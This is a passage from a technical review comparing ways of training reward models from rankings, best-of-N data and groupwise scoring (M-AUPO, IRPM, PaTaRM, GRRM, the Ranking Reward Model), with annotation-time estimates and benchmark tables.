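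*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves that longer rankings help if the learner chooses what to rank. Its algorithm, M-AUPO, receives a prompt with many candidate responses. It starts with the pair whose comparison it estimates to be most informative, then repeatedly adds the response that most raises the set's average uncertainty. It stops when the set has K responses or when any addition would lower the average. An annotator then ranks the set, and the algorithm updates its estimate before the next round. After T rounds, the final policy picks the response with the highest estimated score.

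Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks faster with T, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most

(d / T) · √(1/|S_1| + 1/|S_2| + … + 1/|S_T|)

where d is the number of features and |S_t| the number of responses ranked in round t. If every set has K responses, this equals d / √(KT), so doubling the length of the rankings helps as much as doubling their number. The proof works because the total uncertainty is limited. The selection rule ensures that the chosen set is, on average, at least as uncertain as the comparison that matters most, between the best response and the policy's current pick. Ranking a set of K then uses up about K times that much uncertainty.

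Lee and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat a rate of d / (K√T). Treating the two rates as scaling laws implies that a ranking of four responses is worth between two and four pairs, and the 3.8 in the table above falls within that range.

In simulations with five features and 100 candidate responses, M-AUPO improved steadily as K rose from 2 to 10. For K = 5, its shortfall after 200 rounds was 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with split rankings. Ranking five random responses gave a shortfall of 0.07 to 0.08, and a baseline that compared only pairs gave 0.13 to 0.14. Much of the improvement over pairs therefore came from ranking more responses. Longer rankings also helped on two datasets of real questions and answers, but a reward model supplied those rankings, so the experiments don't show how well people would rank that many responses.

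Splitting rankings into pairs worked better in these simulations, even though the full likelihood is more efficient in theory. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the selection step, which must approximate an average over possible rankings when it uses the full likelihood but not when it uses pairs.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) avoided that complication by choosing at random which images to rank. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task, and the team trained reward models on the rankings, either whole or split into pairs. None of the nine comparisons between the two methods showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The team also trained a reward model on single pairs, using the same number of queries.

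| Data from each query | Drawer opening | Door closing | Button pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Ranking of 3, fitted whole | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranking of 4, fitted whole | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking of 5, fitted whole | 81% | 54% | 26% |

The figures are the final policies' success rates. Rankings had no consistent advantage, even though a ranking of five responses contains ten pairs. With only five runs per method, most of these averages have standard errors above 10 points, so rankings could have a moderate benefit that the experiment didn't detect. Still, the results don't support the idea that ten pairs from one ranking are as useful as ten separate comparisons.

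### Picking the best of N

Many datasets use a simpler procedure. A model generates N responses, and an annotator or another model picks the best as the chosen response in a pair. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse how N affects the reward model through the margin and connectivity from their earlier work.

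A larger N widens the margin. To get an exact formula, they consider a variant in which the rejected response is a fresh random draw. If each individual response is rare, the learned gap between responses y and y′ is

r(y) − r(y′) = (N − 1) · log(F(y) / F(y′))

where F is the share of responses that are no better than the one in question. For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 for N = 2 and 2.84 for N = 8, so the predicted probability that the better one wins rises from 60% to 94%. A wider gap makes it less likely that an estimation error will reverse the order.

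However, connectivity falls as N grows, because the chosen response is nearly always close to the top and the data then contain few comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise a large N when preference labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when generated responses are scarce and labels are cheap.

They tested this on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a Skywork reward model as the simulated annotator. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. N = 16 therefore needed a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many responses (32,768 against 16,384). On synthetic data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. This reversal did not appear on UltraFeedback.

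The saving in labels assumes that picking the best of 16 responses takes little more effort than choosing between two. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues estimate at most log2(N), or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would require 30,720 comparisons, almost four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. The larger N saves effort only if people can pick the best of 16 in less than four times the time of one comparison. That may be realistic for images, which people can scan quickly, but much less so for long answers.

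Changing which responses enter the pool can improve the reward model without more labels. The model learns a larger gap between two responses when more of the pool falls between them in quality. On a safety dataset whose test pairs compare harmful responses with acceptable ones, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

### How long people take

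Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people answering different kinds of query used to teach a classifier whether words are positive or negative. People labelled one word, picked and labelled the most positive or most negative of four, or ranked four and marked where the positive ones ended. The researchers then used simulated annotators based on crowdsourced ratings to find how many queries of each kind the classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying that number by the time per query gives the total time for each kind.

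| Query | Time per query | Queries needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick and label one of four | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking cut the number of queries by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word took more than twice as many queries as ranking but slightly less total time.

Model responses take far longer to judge than words. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) recorded an average of about 57 seconds per preference judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to difficult questions.

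By the earlier calculation, a ranking of four saves time if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one comparison. If reading takes most of the time, ranking four responses should take about twice as long as comparing two, which would nearly halve the time needed to collect the same information. If annotators work through the responses pair by pair, sorting four can take five comparisons, and ranking would be slower than collecting the same information through separate comparisons. The span study gives some support to the first case, because annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took only 9% longer than those who just chose an answer. But ranking four long answers also requires remembering them all, which marking passages does not.

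*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares groupwise and pairwise judgements more directly, using videos of simulated robots. Its interface displays clusters of similar behaviours and lets people compare whole groups at once. In an evaluation with experts, it yielded 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison in the same time. Preferences from the same group comparison carry overlapping information, so the gain in information per hour was probably smaller.

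## Comparing groups of generated scores: IRPM

Rankings draw more comparisons from each annotator. Other methods, such as Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), keep the ordinary pair, with one preferred response, and have a generative reward model score each response several times. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) first described IRPM in a January preprint, *IRPO*, under the name Intergroup Relative Preference Optimization. The renamed version, *IRPM*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

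IRPM addresses the large number of judgements needed to compare responses in pairs. Many of the best generative judges compare two responses at a time, so comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 written judgements. A knockout tournament finds the best candidate in 99 comparisons, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every candidate. A pairwise judge's verdict can also change when the two responses swap places.

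Pointwise scoring needs only 100 judgements, and the order of the responses can't affect them. But Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *PaTaRM* that pointwise judges usually learn from numerical ratings, which are expensive and noisy. A judge can also learn to imitate the distribution of scores instead of analysing the responses. This happened when Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained a pointwise judge on rule-based scores, so they switched to pairs.

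The pairwise baseline already gets pointwise scores from pairs. But a generative model's score is part of a sampled text, so the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss can't pass through it directly. IRPM uses reinforcement learning instead.

### From one pair to two groups of scores

The model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. For each one, it reads the prompt and that response, writes a critique covering six criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It does this G times for each response, and the scores vary because the text is sampled.

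For fixed scores, the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Here the scores are random, so the corresponding probability is an average over possible scores:

P(chosen wins) = E[σ(s^c − s^r)]

where s^c is a sampled score for the chosen response and s^r one for the rejected response. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces this expectation with an average over the samples:

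P(chosen wins) ≈ (1/G²) Σ_i Σ_j σ(s_i^c − s_j^r)

Each chosen score meets each rejected score, so 2G outputs produce G² comparisons. Averaging over only the comparisons that involve a given output gives that output's soft reward:

- chosen output i: (1/G) Σ_j σ(s_i^c − s_j^r)
- rejected output j: (1/G) Σ_i σ(s_i^c − s_j^r)

A chosen output therefore earns more by scoring above the rejected group, and a rejected output earns more by scoring below the chosen group.

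The win-rate reward replaces σ with 1 if the chosen score is higher and 0 otherwise. Its average over either group is the share of all G² comparisons in which the chosen score is higher, which statisticians call the AUC.

The rule-based reward compares each score with a summary of the other group, θ, which can be its mean, its median or one end of a confidence interval:

- chosen output i: +1 if s_i^c > θ_r + δ, otherwise −1
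- rejected output j: +1 if s_j^r < θ_c − δ, otherwise −1

The ICML version adds the margin δ. All three designs reduce the reward for outputs in the wrong format. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages within each group, so it compares chosen outputs with other chosen outputs and rejected outputs with other rejected outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose G is 2, and the model scores the chosen response 8 and 6 and the rejected response 5 and 7. The chosen response wins three of the four comparisons (8 against 5, 8 against 7 and 6 against 5), for a win rate of 3/4. The soft estimate is 0.67. The rule-based column uses group means and no margin.

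| Output | Score | Soft reward | Win-rate reward | Rule-based reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, first | 8 | 0.84 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chosen, second | 6 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Rejected, first | 5 | 0.84 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rejected, second | 7 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

For the win-rate reward, each group has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are (1 − 0.75)/0.25 = +1 and (0.5 − 0.75)/0.25 = −1. The other two designs give the same advantages, because normalisation removes the scale of the rewards and each group has only two outputs.

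The designs differ once the model orders a pair reliably. If the chosen scores are 9 and 8 and the rejected ones 3 and 2, every output gets a win-rate reward of 1. The rewards within each group are identical, so all the advantages are zero and training doesn't change the scores. The soft rewards for the two chosen outputs are 0.998 and 0.995, and normalisation turns this tiny difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The soft reward therefore keeps pushing chosen scores towards 10 and rejected scores towards 0, however well the model already separates them.

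If the scores are reversed, so that the chosen response gets 3 and 2 and the rejected one 9 and 8, the win-rate and rule-based rewards are again equal within each group, and the pair has no effect on this update. The Bradley–Terry loss would react most strongly to this kind of pair. Under these two reward designs, the label on a consistently misjudged pair has no effect on training until sampling happens to produce a better score. Sampling therefore needs some randomness. Song and colleagues find that a low sampling temperature makes the outputs too similar for informative comparisons, while a high one makes training less stable.

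### Results on four benchmarks

Song and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. They removed pairs with slight or no preference and inputs longer than 3,072 tokens, which left about 21,000 of the more than 40,000 pairs. The main base model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and some later experiments used Qwen3-8B.

They tested the model on RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE consists of 10,200 human preferences from Arena and 12,700 pairs in which one response is verifiably correct. The results below are for the median version in the January preprint. With eight votes, the model scores each response eight times and averages the scores.

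| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B before training | After training | After training, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 60.2 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| RM-Bench | 76.9 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.5 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Average | 71.8 | 75.1 | 78.7 |

Training raised the average by 3.3 points, and voting raised it by another 3.6 without any new labels. Part of the gain from voting comes from breaking ties, which occur when a pointwise judge gives two responses the same score. The 32B model in the ICML version tied on 8.2% of pairs, and eight votes reduced this to 0.47%.

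Training with the soft reward lowered the model's average score to 68.3, while the other designs averaged between 74.6 and 75.1. In the soft reward's training logs, scores piled up at 0 and 10, as expected from the example above. The median had the highest average only because of JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, so the small differences among the other designs don't establish which is best.

Writing a critique before scoring also helped. A model that did this averaged 75.1, while one trained to output only scores averaged 73.5. When GPT-5 assigned scores after reading only the critiques, the average was 73.9, so the critiques contained much of the judgement behind the scores.

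### Comparisons on the same pairs

The preprint reports that IRPM beats a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same dataset. IRPM scored 1.0 points higher than NVIDIA's 70B scalar model on RM-Bench and 5.8 points higher on JudgeBench. But the two started from different base models, and Qwen3-32B was already within about two points of the scalar model before training on these pairs. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the training method and the base model.

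PaTaRM appeared a few months before IRPM. Like IRPM, it samples a group of scores for each response and compares each score with the other group's mean. An output earns a positive reward if its score is on the correct side of that mean (above it for the preferred response, below it for the rejected one) and no reward otherwise. The model also writes its own criteria for each prompt. PaTaRM offers a cleaner test because Jian and colleagues also trained scalar models from the same Qwen3 base models on the same pairs.

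| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Scalar, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Scalar, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The scalar models scored higher on RewardBench, but PaTaRM scored higher on RM-Bench by a much larger margin. Scalar training left the models slightly worse on RM-Bench than the generative models they started from. In best-of-8 selection, PaTaRM's advantage depended on which policy generated the responses. With responses from Qwen3-4B, the 8B PaTaRM model's picks won 20.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4.1 nano, while the scalar model's picks won 14.7%, barely more than random picks. With responses from GPT-4o mini, both models' picks won about 59.9%.

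Before reinforcement learning on 20,853 pairs, PaTaRM was fine-tuned on assessments that a 72B model had written for another 17,817 pairs. These assessments convey the larger model's reasoning as well as the preference, so they gave PaTaRM some help that the scalar models could not use.

Song and colleagues recommend a fixed reward for getting the direction right, but the 8B PaTaRM model collapsed late in training with a constant reward. It remained stable with a reward of 1.2 for margins up to two points and 1.4 for larger ones. This reward stops growing above two points, so it can't keep pushing scores to the ends of the scale as IRPM's soft reward did.

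### What pointwise scoring saves

The ICML version compares IRPM with a pairwise generative judge trained from the same Qwen3-8B model. Both sampled the same number of outputs for each pair, with the pairwise judge generating 2G comparisons and IRPM generating G critiques of each response. The figures are averages over RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| G | Outputs per training pair | Pairwise judge | IRPM |
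|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 74.9 | 74.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 75.1 | 73.7 |

The pairwise judge was more accurate each time, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. It has the advantage of seeing both responses. IRPM trades some accuracy for scoring that takes much less compute when there are many candidates.

That saving also appears in policy training, where Song and colleagues timed three reward models built on Qwen3-32B with the same data and hardware. The pairwise judge was RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). It first writes criteria for a chat question, or solves a reasoning problem itself, and then picks the better of two responses.

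| Reward model | Reward model training | Policy training | Scoring time per policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, a pairwise generative judge, but shortened policy training by 61 hours, which cut the total from 168 hours to 129. The scalar model, the ordinary pairwise baseline, needed only 59 hours in total.

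The preprint compares policies trained with IRPM and with the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM), a pairwise judge. With eight responses per prompt, RRM makes 32 comparisons by pairing each response with four random others, while IRPM needs eight scores. A 7B policy trained with IRPM scored 57.3 on MMLU-Pro and 43.3 on GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, while the policy trained with RRM scored 56.4 and 41.0. Song and colleagues took the RRM results from the original RRM paper instead of repeating the training, so small differences in setup could explain these gaps. The questions on both tests also have correct answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the policy serves people's preferences.

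### What the training-set sizes leave out

IRPM's training set of 21,000 pairs is small compared with those of other generative reward models. Song and colleagues list the sizes and scores below, and the scores are without voting.

| Model | Training examples listed | PPE Correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRPM, 32B | 21,000 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| J1, 32B | 22,000 | 76.8 | 93.6 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 73,000 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
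| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 237,000 | 59.8 | 86.0 |
| RRM, 32B | 420,000 | 75.3 | 91.2 |

J1 has the highest scores here, and its training pairs contain no human preference labels. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 17,000 pairs from real user prompts, using a model's answer to a distorted version of each prompt as the rejected response. In another 5,000 pairs, the rejected response was a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They also trained a pointwise version on the same pairs, before either PaTaRM or IRPM appeared. It scores the two responses separately and receives a reward of 1 if the scores are in the right order.

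The other totals also count different things. RM-R1 was trained on a cleaned subset of Skywork's 2024 pairs, most of them judged by models, along with code and mathematics pairs. Its instruction-tuned versions were first trained on 8,700 reasoning traces written by stronger models, while the version in the table started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. IRPM's total leaves out labels too. Each of its 21,000 pairs received three or more judgements, which makes at least 63,000 preference labels, not counting those on the pairs the team discarded.

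DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model and a generative one from Gemma-2-27B. Published comparisons list 237,000 training examples for each. The generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles and critiques before scoring.

| Benchmark | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
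| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

The generative model's average is only 1.3 points higher than the scalar model's, and nearly all of that lead comes from RMB, another reward benchmark. The scalar model did better on both parts of PPE, including the part made of real human preferences. Using more computation for scoring widened the gap. The generative model's average rose to 71.0 with 32 votes, and to 72.8 when a second reward model filtered the votes.

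Even here, the generative and scalar models had unequal training data. The 237,000 examples cover only the reinforcement learning stage. Before that stage, the generative model trained on about 1.25 million examples, of which 1.07 million were general instructions and the rest were sampled critiques that matched the known preferences. The scalar model trained only on the reinforcement learning data, minus ratings of single responses. Without the general instructions, the fine-tuned generative model's average fell from 68.8 to 63.3, below the scalar model's. The generative model's small advantage after so much additional training is weak evidence that generative models need fewer preference labels.

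### More scores from the same label

With G = 4, IRPM makes 16 comparisons from each pair of responses, but they all rely on the same human preference label. If that label is wrong, all 16 reward the wrong order. Sampling more scores only gives a more precise estimate of how often the current model prefers the chosen response, and the benefit soon stops growing. In the 8B experiment, going from two to four scores per response added 2.4 points, but going from four to eight lost 0.3.

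IRPM may still need fewer preference labels to reach a given accuracy, because a generative model can already judge responses fairly well before it sees any. Testing this would require learning curves for IRPM and a scalar model built on the same base model, but the paper reports none. It trains on one set of about 21,000 pairs, so there is no way to calculate a break-even ratio.

The nearest substitute is an experiment on PaTaRM in which Jian and colleagues flipped some of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on RewardBench. By the earlier approximation, flipping 20% leaves each label worth (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 of a clean one. The scalar model's best accuracy during training declined steadily as noise increased, while PaTaRM's was higher with 10–20% noise than with clean labels. This hints that PaTaRM could work with fewer labels, although the best accuracy in a training run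 overstates typical performance, and random errors are not the same as missing data.

At 50% noise, the labels contain no information. The scalar model's accuracy fell to chance, but PaTaRM recovered some of its accuracy after an initial drop. That recovery can't have come from the labels, and Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to ranking ability the model gained in earlier fine-tuning.

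## Scoring a group of candidates together: GRRM

IRPM scores each response separately and compares the scores afterwards. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the Group Relative Reward Model, a generative reward model for machine translation that compares candidates while scoring them. Given a source sentence and two to four candidate translations, it writes an analysis of how the translations differ, ranks them, and gives each a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

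For example, a Chinese menu notice literally offers a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. One candidate translation says "75% off" and the other says "25% off". When DeepSeek-R1 scored them separately, it gave both a 10, since each is fluent and plausible on its own. When it read them together, it gave "75% off" a 1 and the correct translation, "25% off", a 10.

### Why identical scores stop GRPO from learning

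GRPO measures each score against the group's average, so it learns only from differences within the group. Here are three sets of scores for four translations and the advantages that result:

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 6 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 10, 8, 7, 3 | 1.18, 0.39, 0, −1.57 |

In the first row, the reward has no effect on the policy, even if one of the translations contains a serious error. In the second row, training discourages the worst translation but treats the other three as equally good.

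Yang and colleagues call the first problem score saturation. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations when scoring them separately and to 22–40% when scoring them together. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

The same problem occurs with chatbot responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs tied. On another set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the separate scores tied but the reference labels favored one response, the direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences between many of the responses it had scored equally.

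Pointwise scoring doesn't have to saturate, however. A scalar reward model outputs a decimal number, so it almost never produces an exact tie. IRPM's pointwise scores also tied far less often than GPT-5's.

### Training on groups that Gemini ranked

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and about 18,800 samples of Chinese–English translation. Samples with two, three and four candidate translations appear in the ratio 1:1:3. A small translation model wrote the candidates, and half the time the team added a human reference translation to the group. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the translations in each group together.

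Training has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to compare candidates in the required format. Reinforcement learning on the same data then rewards it for getting the order right:

ranking reward = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs in the group

A predicted tie is correct only if Gemini also tied the pair. Suppose Gemini's scores for four candidates are 9, 7, 7 and 3, and the model's are 9, 8, 6 and 4. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly but gives different scores to the two candidates that Gemini tied, so its reward is 5/6, or about 0.83. A second reward, also between 0 and 1, measures how closely the gaps between scores match Gemini's, and is 0.53 here. The model gets no reward if its written ranking contradicts its scores.

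Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the external test sets from 62.3% to 64.4%, so fine-tuning had already done most of the work.

### One test set accounts for the lead

The team also trained a Bradley–Terry model as a pairwise baseline, using the same base model and preferences derived from the same Gemini annotations. On held-out groups labelled by Gemini, GRRM scored 83.2%, slightly above the baseline's 82.6%. The table shows the accuracy of both models and a pointwise generative model on the external tests.

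| Test set | Pairwise baseline | GRRM | Pointwise generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 news, Chinese to English | 58.2% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 2022 general, English to Chinese | 66.5% | 62.1% | 39.4% |
| 2022 general, Chinese to English | 64.9% | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| 2022 general, English to German | 58.1% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| 2022 general, English to Russian | 66.1% | 66.4% | 54.8% |
| **Average of these five** | 62.8% | 62.5% | 50.6% |
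| Challenge set | 58.8% | 73.9% | 38.4% |
| **Average of all six** | 62.1% | 64.4% | 48.6% |

Professional annotators supplied the scores for the first five tests, and the pairwise baseline is slightly ahead on those. GRRM's overall average is still 2.3 points higher, entirely because of its 15.1-point lead on the challenge set. That lead adds 2.5 points to its average relative to the baseline's, and the other five tests lower it by 0.2.

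That set contains 396 sentences with idioms, slang and specialist terms. Each test pairs an expert's translation with the best of four machine translations and assumes that the expert's is better. The sampling error is only about two points for each model, so the lead is not due to chance. But the lead only shows that GRRM is good at telling an expert's translation of a difficult sentence from a weak model's, which is a narrower skill than ranking translations in general.

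GRRM also had more information to learn from than the Bradley–Terry model, which received only Gemini's preferences and not its written comparisons of the candidates.

### Group context and written reasoning

Unlike the pairwise baseline, GRRM receives the candidates together and generates written reasoning before it scores them. The pointwise generative model also generates written reasoning, but it receives one translation at a time. Its average of 48.6% is 15.8 points below GRRM's and 13.5 below the scalar model's, so written reasoning alone did not help.

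This baseline was at a disadvantage, though. Its ties usually count as errors, and it was trained to reproduce Gemini's scores rather than to order pairs correctly. Gemini also gave those scores one candidate at a time, which is less accurate than scoring candidates together. A pointwise model trained on pairs, like IRPM, would have been a stronger baseline.

Comparing the same untrained judge in both modes avoids the problem of unequal training. Gemini's average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 70.1% when it scored the candidates together rather than separately, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 51.7% to 67.7%. Both models wrote out their reasoning in both modes, so the gains came from the group context, partly because it removed ties.

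Two existing translation metrics, MT-Ranker and COMET-poly, take another candidate as input but produce no reasoning. They scored 65.7% and 66.6% on the challenge set, between the pairwise baseline and GRRM, which suggests that the extra candidate and the reasoning both help with difficult sentences. However, the two metrics averaged only 54.0% and 51.0% on the other five tests, and their training also differs from GRRM's.

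Group context had a smaller effect in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), which trained a policy on questions about images. One off-the-shelf judge, gpt-oss-20b, either scored each response separately or ranked all the responses with correct answers together. The share of test answers that were both correct and consistent with their stated reasoning was 47.4% without a judge, 52.3% with separate scores and 54.7% with joint ranking.

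### Training translators

Yang and colleagues then used each reward model to train two translation policies with GRPO, in groups of four. One reasoned before translating and the other translated directly. The figures below are averages of five results on general and challenge texts, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. BLEURT is an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference.

| Reward | Policy that reasons | Policy that translates directly |
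|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Pointwise generative | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| Pairwise baseline | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| BLEURT | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GRRM | 86.7 | 83.4 |

GRRM gave the best average for both policies, but its lead over the pairwise baseline was 10 points for the first and only 0.7 for the second. With the pairwise reward, the reasoning policy improved at translating into English but often wrote English when the task called for another language. The pointwise generative reward led to the same failure with both policies. GRRM may have avoided this failure because an English answer stands out beside three in the right language.

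The pairwise reward may have failed because of the policy's fine-tuning data rather than its reasoning. The team had fine-tuned the reasoning policy only on Chinese–English data, but the direct policy on ten languages, so the reasoning policy may have been more likely to slip into English.

On the challenge sentences, the best GRRM-trained policy scored 88.6 for translation into English and 83.3 for translation into Chinese. These scores are close to those of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was also the judge, which scored 88.0 and 84.4. An independent judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, also scored the policy higher after GRPO, at 89.3 and 87.2 compared with 82.8 and 75.1 before.

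### The Ranking Reward Model

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, January 2026) presents another joint scorer, the Ranking Reward Model. It takes four responses and outputs their order through a classification layer, without generating any written reasoning.

GRRM's training rankings come from three sources. An automatic check places correct answers above incorrect ones. A scalar reward model's scores set the order within each class. If the scalar model rates an incorrect answer above a correct one, the team discards the scalar model's scores and has a stronger language model rank the responses.

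On eight mathematics benchmarks, training with these rankings raised an 8B policy's average to 65.9%, compared with 62.9% for GRPO with correctness rewards alone. But much of this kind of gain may not come from the model's judgement. In a smaller experiment on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the Ranking Reward Model 38.0%, while randomly ordering the responses within each correctness class gave 37.5%, or 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained. This is probably because the method almost eliminates negative advantages for correct answers. When every answer in a group is correct, a random order reinforces some of them and barely penalises the rest, whereas ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. The gain over GRPO also disappeared when the group size rose from 8 to 16, with both methods averaging 55.4%.

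The results for writing were stronger. A 1.7B policy scored 72.9 on WritingBench after training with the raw scores of Skywork's 8B scalar model, 73.6 when the team converted those scores to ranks, and 81.3 with the Ranking Reward Model. Most of the improvement came from changing the reward model rather than from using ranks. But the team trained the Ranking Reward Model on its own dataset, built from responses to 10,000 prompts, and did not train a scalar model on the same data, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from reading the responses together.

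### Labels from models

Neither paper tests label efficiency. Yang and colleagues trained GRRM on one set of annotations, and neither they nor Niu and colleagues report a learning curve for their reward model. Neither team trained on human preference labels. Gemini simulated the annotator for GRRM, while Niu and colleagues' Ranking Reward Model learned from automatic checks and other models. Any human preferences reached the Ranking Reward Model only indirectly, through those models' training data.

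GRRM also used more comparisons than its number of samples suggests. With groups of two, three and four in the ratio 1:1:3, each annotation contains 4.4 pairs on average, and the full set contains roughly 80,000. These pairs overlap in information, as in any ranking, but a person would still have to read and rank up to four translations to replace one Gemini annotation.

### Longer inputs and changing scores

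Joint scoring can save computation because GRRM writes one assessment for the whole group, while a pointwise generative model writes one for each candidate. A scalar model uses less computation than either. The Ranking Reward Model uses about as much as a scalar one. Training a policy for 100 steps took 79.1 GPU-hours with the Ranking Reward Model and 85.5 with a scalar model.

However, the input grows with every candidate. Sixteen candidates of 2,000 tokens each add up to 32,000 tokens, and a model trained on groups of up to four may rank larger groups less accurately. Niu and colleagues therefore split 16 candidates into four groups and compared the four winners in a final round. This takes five passes and picks the best candidate without ranking the other 15.

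Splitting a group causes another problem, because a candidate's score depends on which others are present. For policy training, the Ranking Reward Model divides eight responses into two groups of four. The best response in each group gets the same initial rank, even if one group is weaker, and only later adjustments for correctness and length can separate the two. Joint scores are also unreliable for comparing responses from different groups or for deciding whether a response is good enough to use, because GRRM can give a high score to the best of four bad translations.

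Some of this doesn't matter for GRPO, since it discards the group's average anyway. But if rewards depend only on rank, their total is the same for every group, so the average reward stays flat even as the policy improves. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO then trains each response to beat the others in its group. With such rewards, the update generally doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed objective. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, training may never settle.

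*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks responses with fewer judge tokens by storing earlier responses to each prompt in order of quality. A judge places each new response among the stored ones individually, then ranks only the new responses that fall in the same interval against each other. On four benchmarks, the policy trained this way averaged 57.3, compared with 53.4 for the best pointwise method. It nearly matched the strongest ranking method with less than half the judge tokens, although the same model served as judge in both training and testing.

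The order of the candidates in the prompt may matter too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of responses in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order was swapped. Those judges had no special training for the task, so GRRM may be more stable, but Yang and colleagues report no test of this. Averaging over several orders would reduce the effect but require extra passes.

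## Contrastive training with in-batch and constructed negatives

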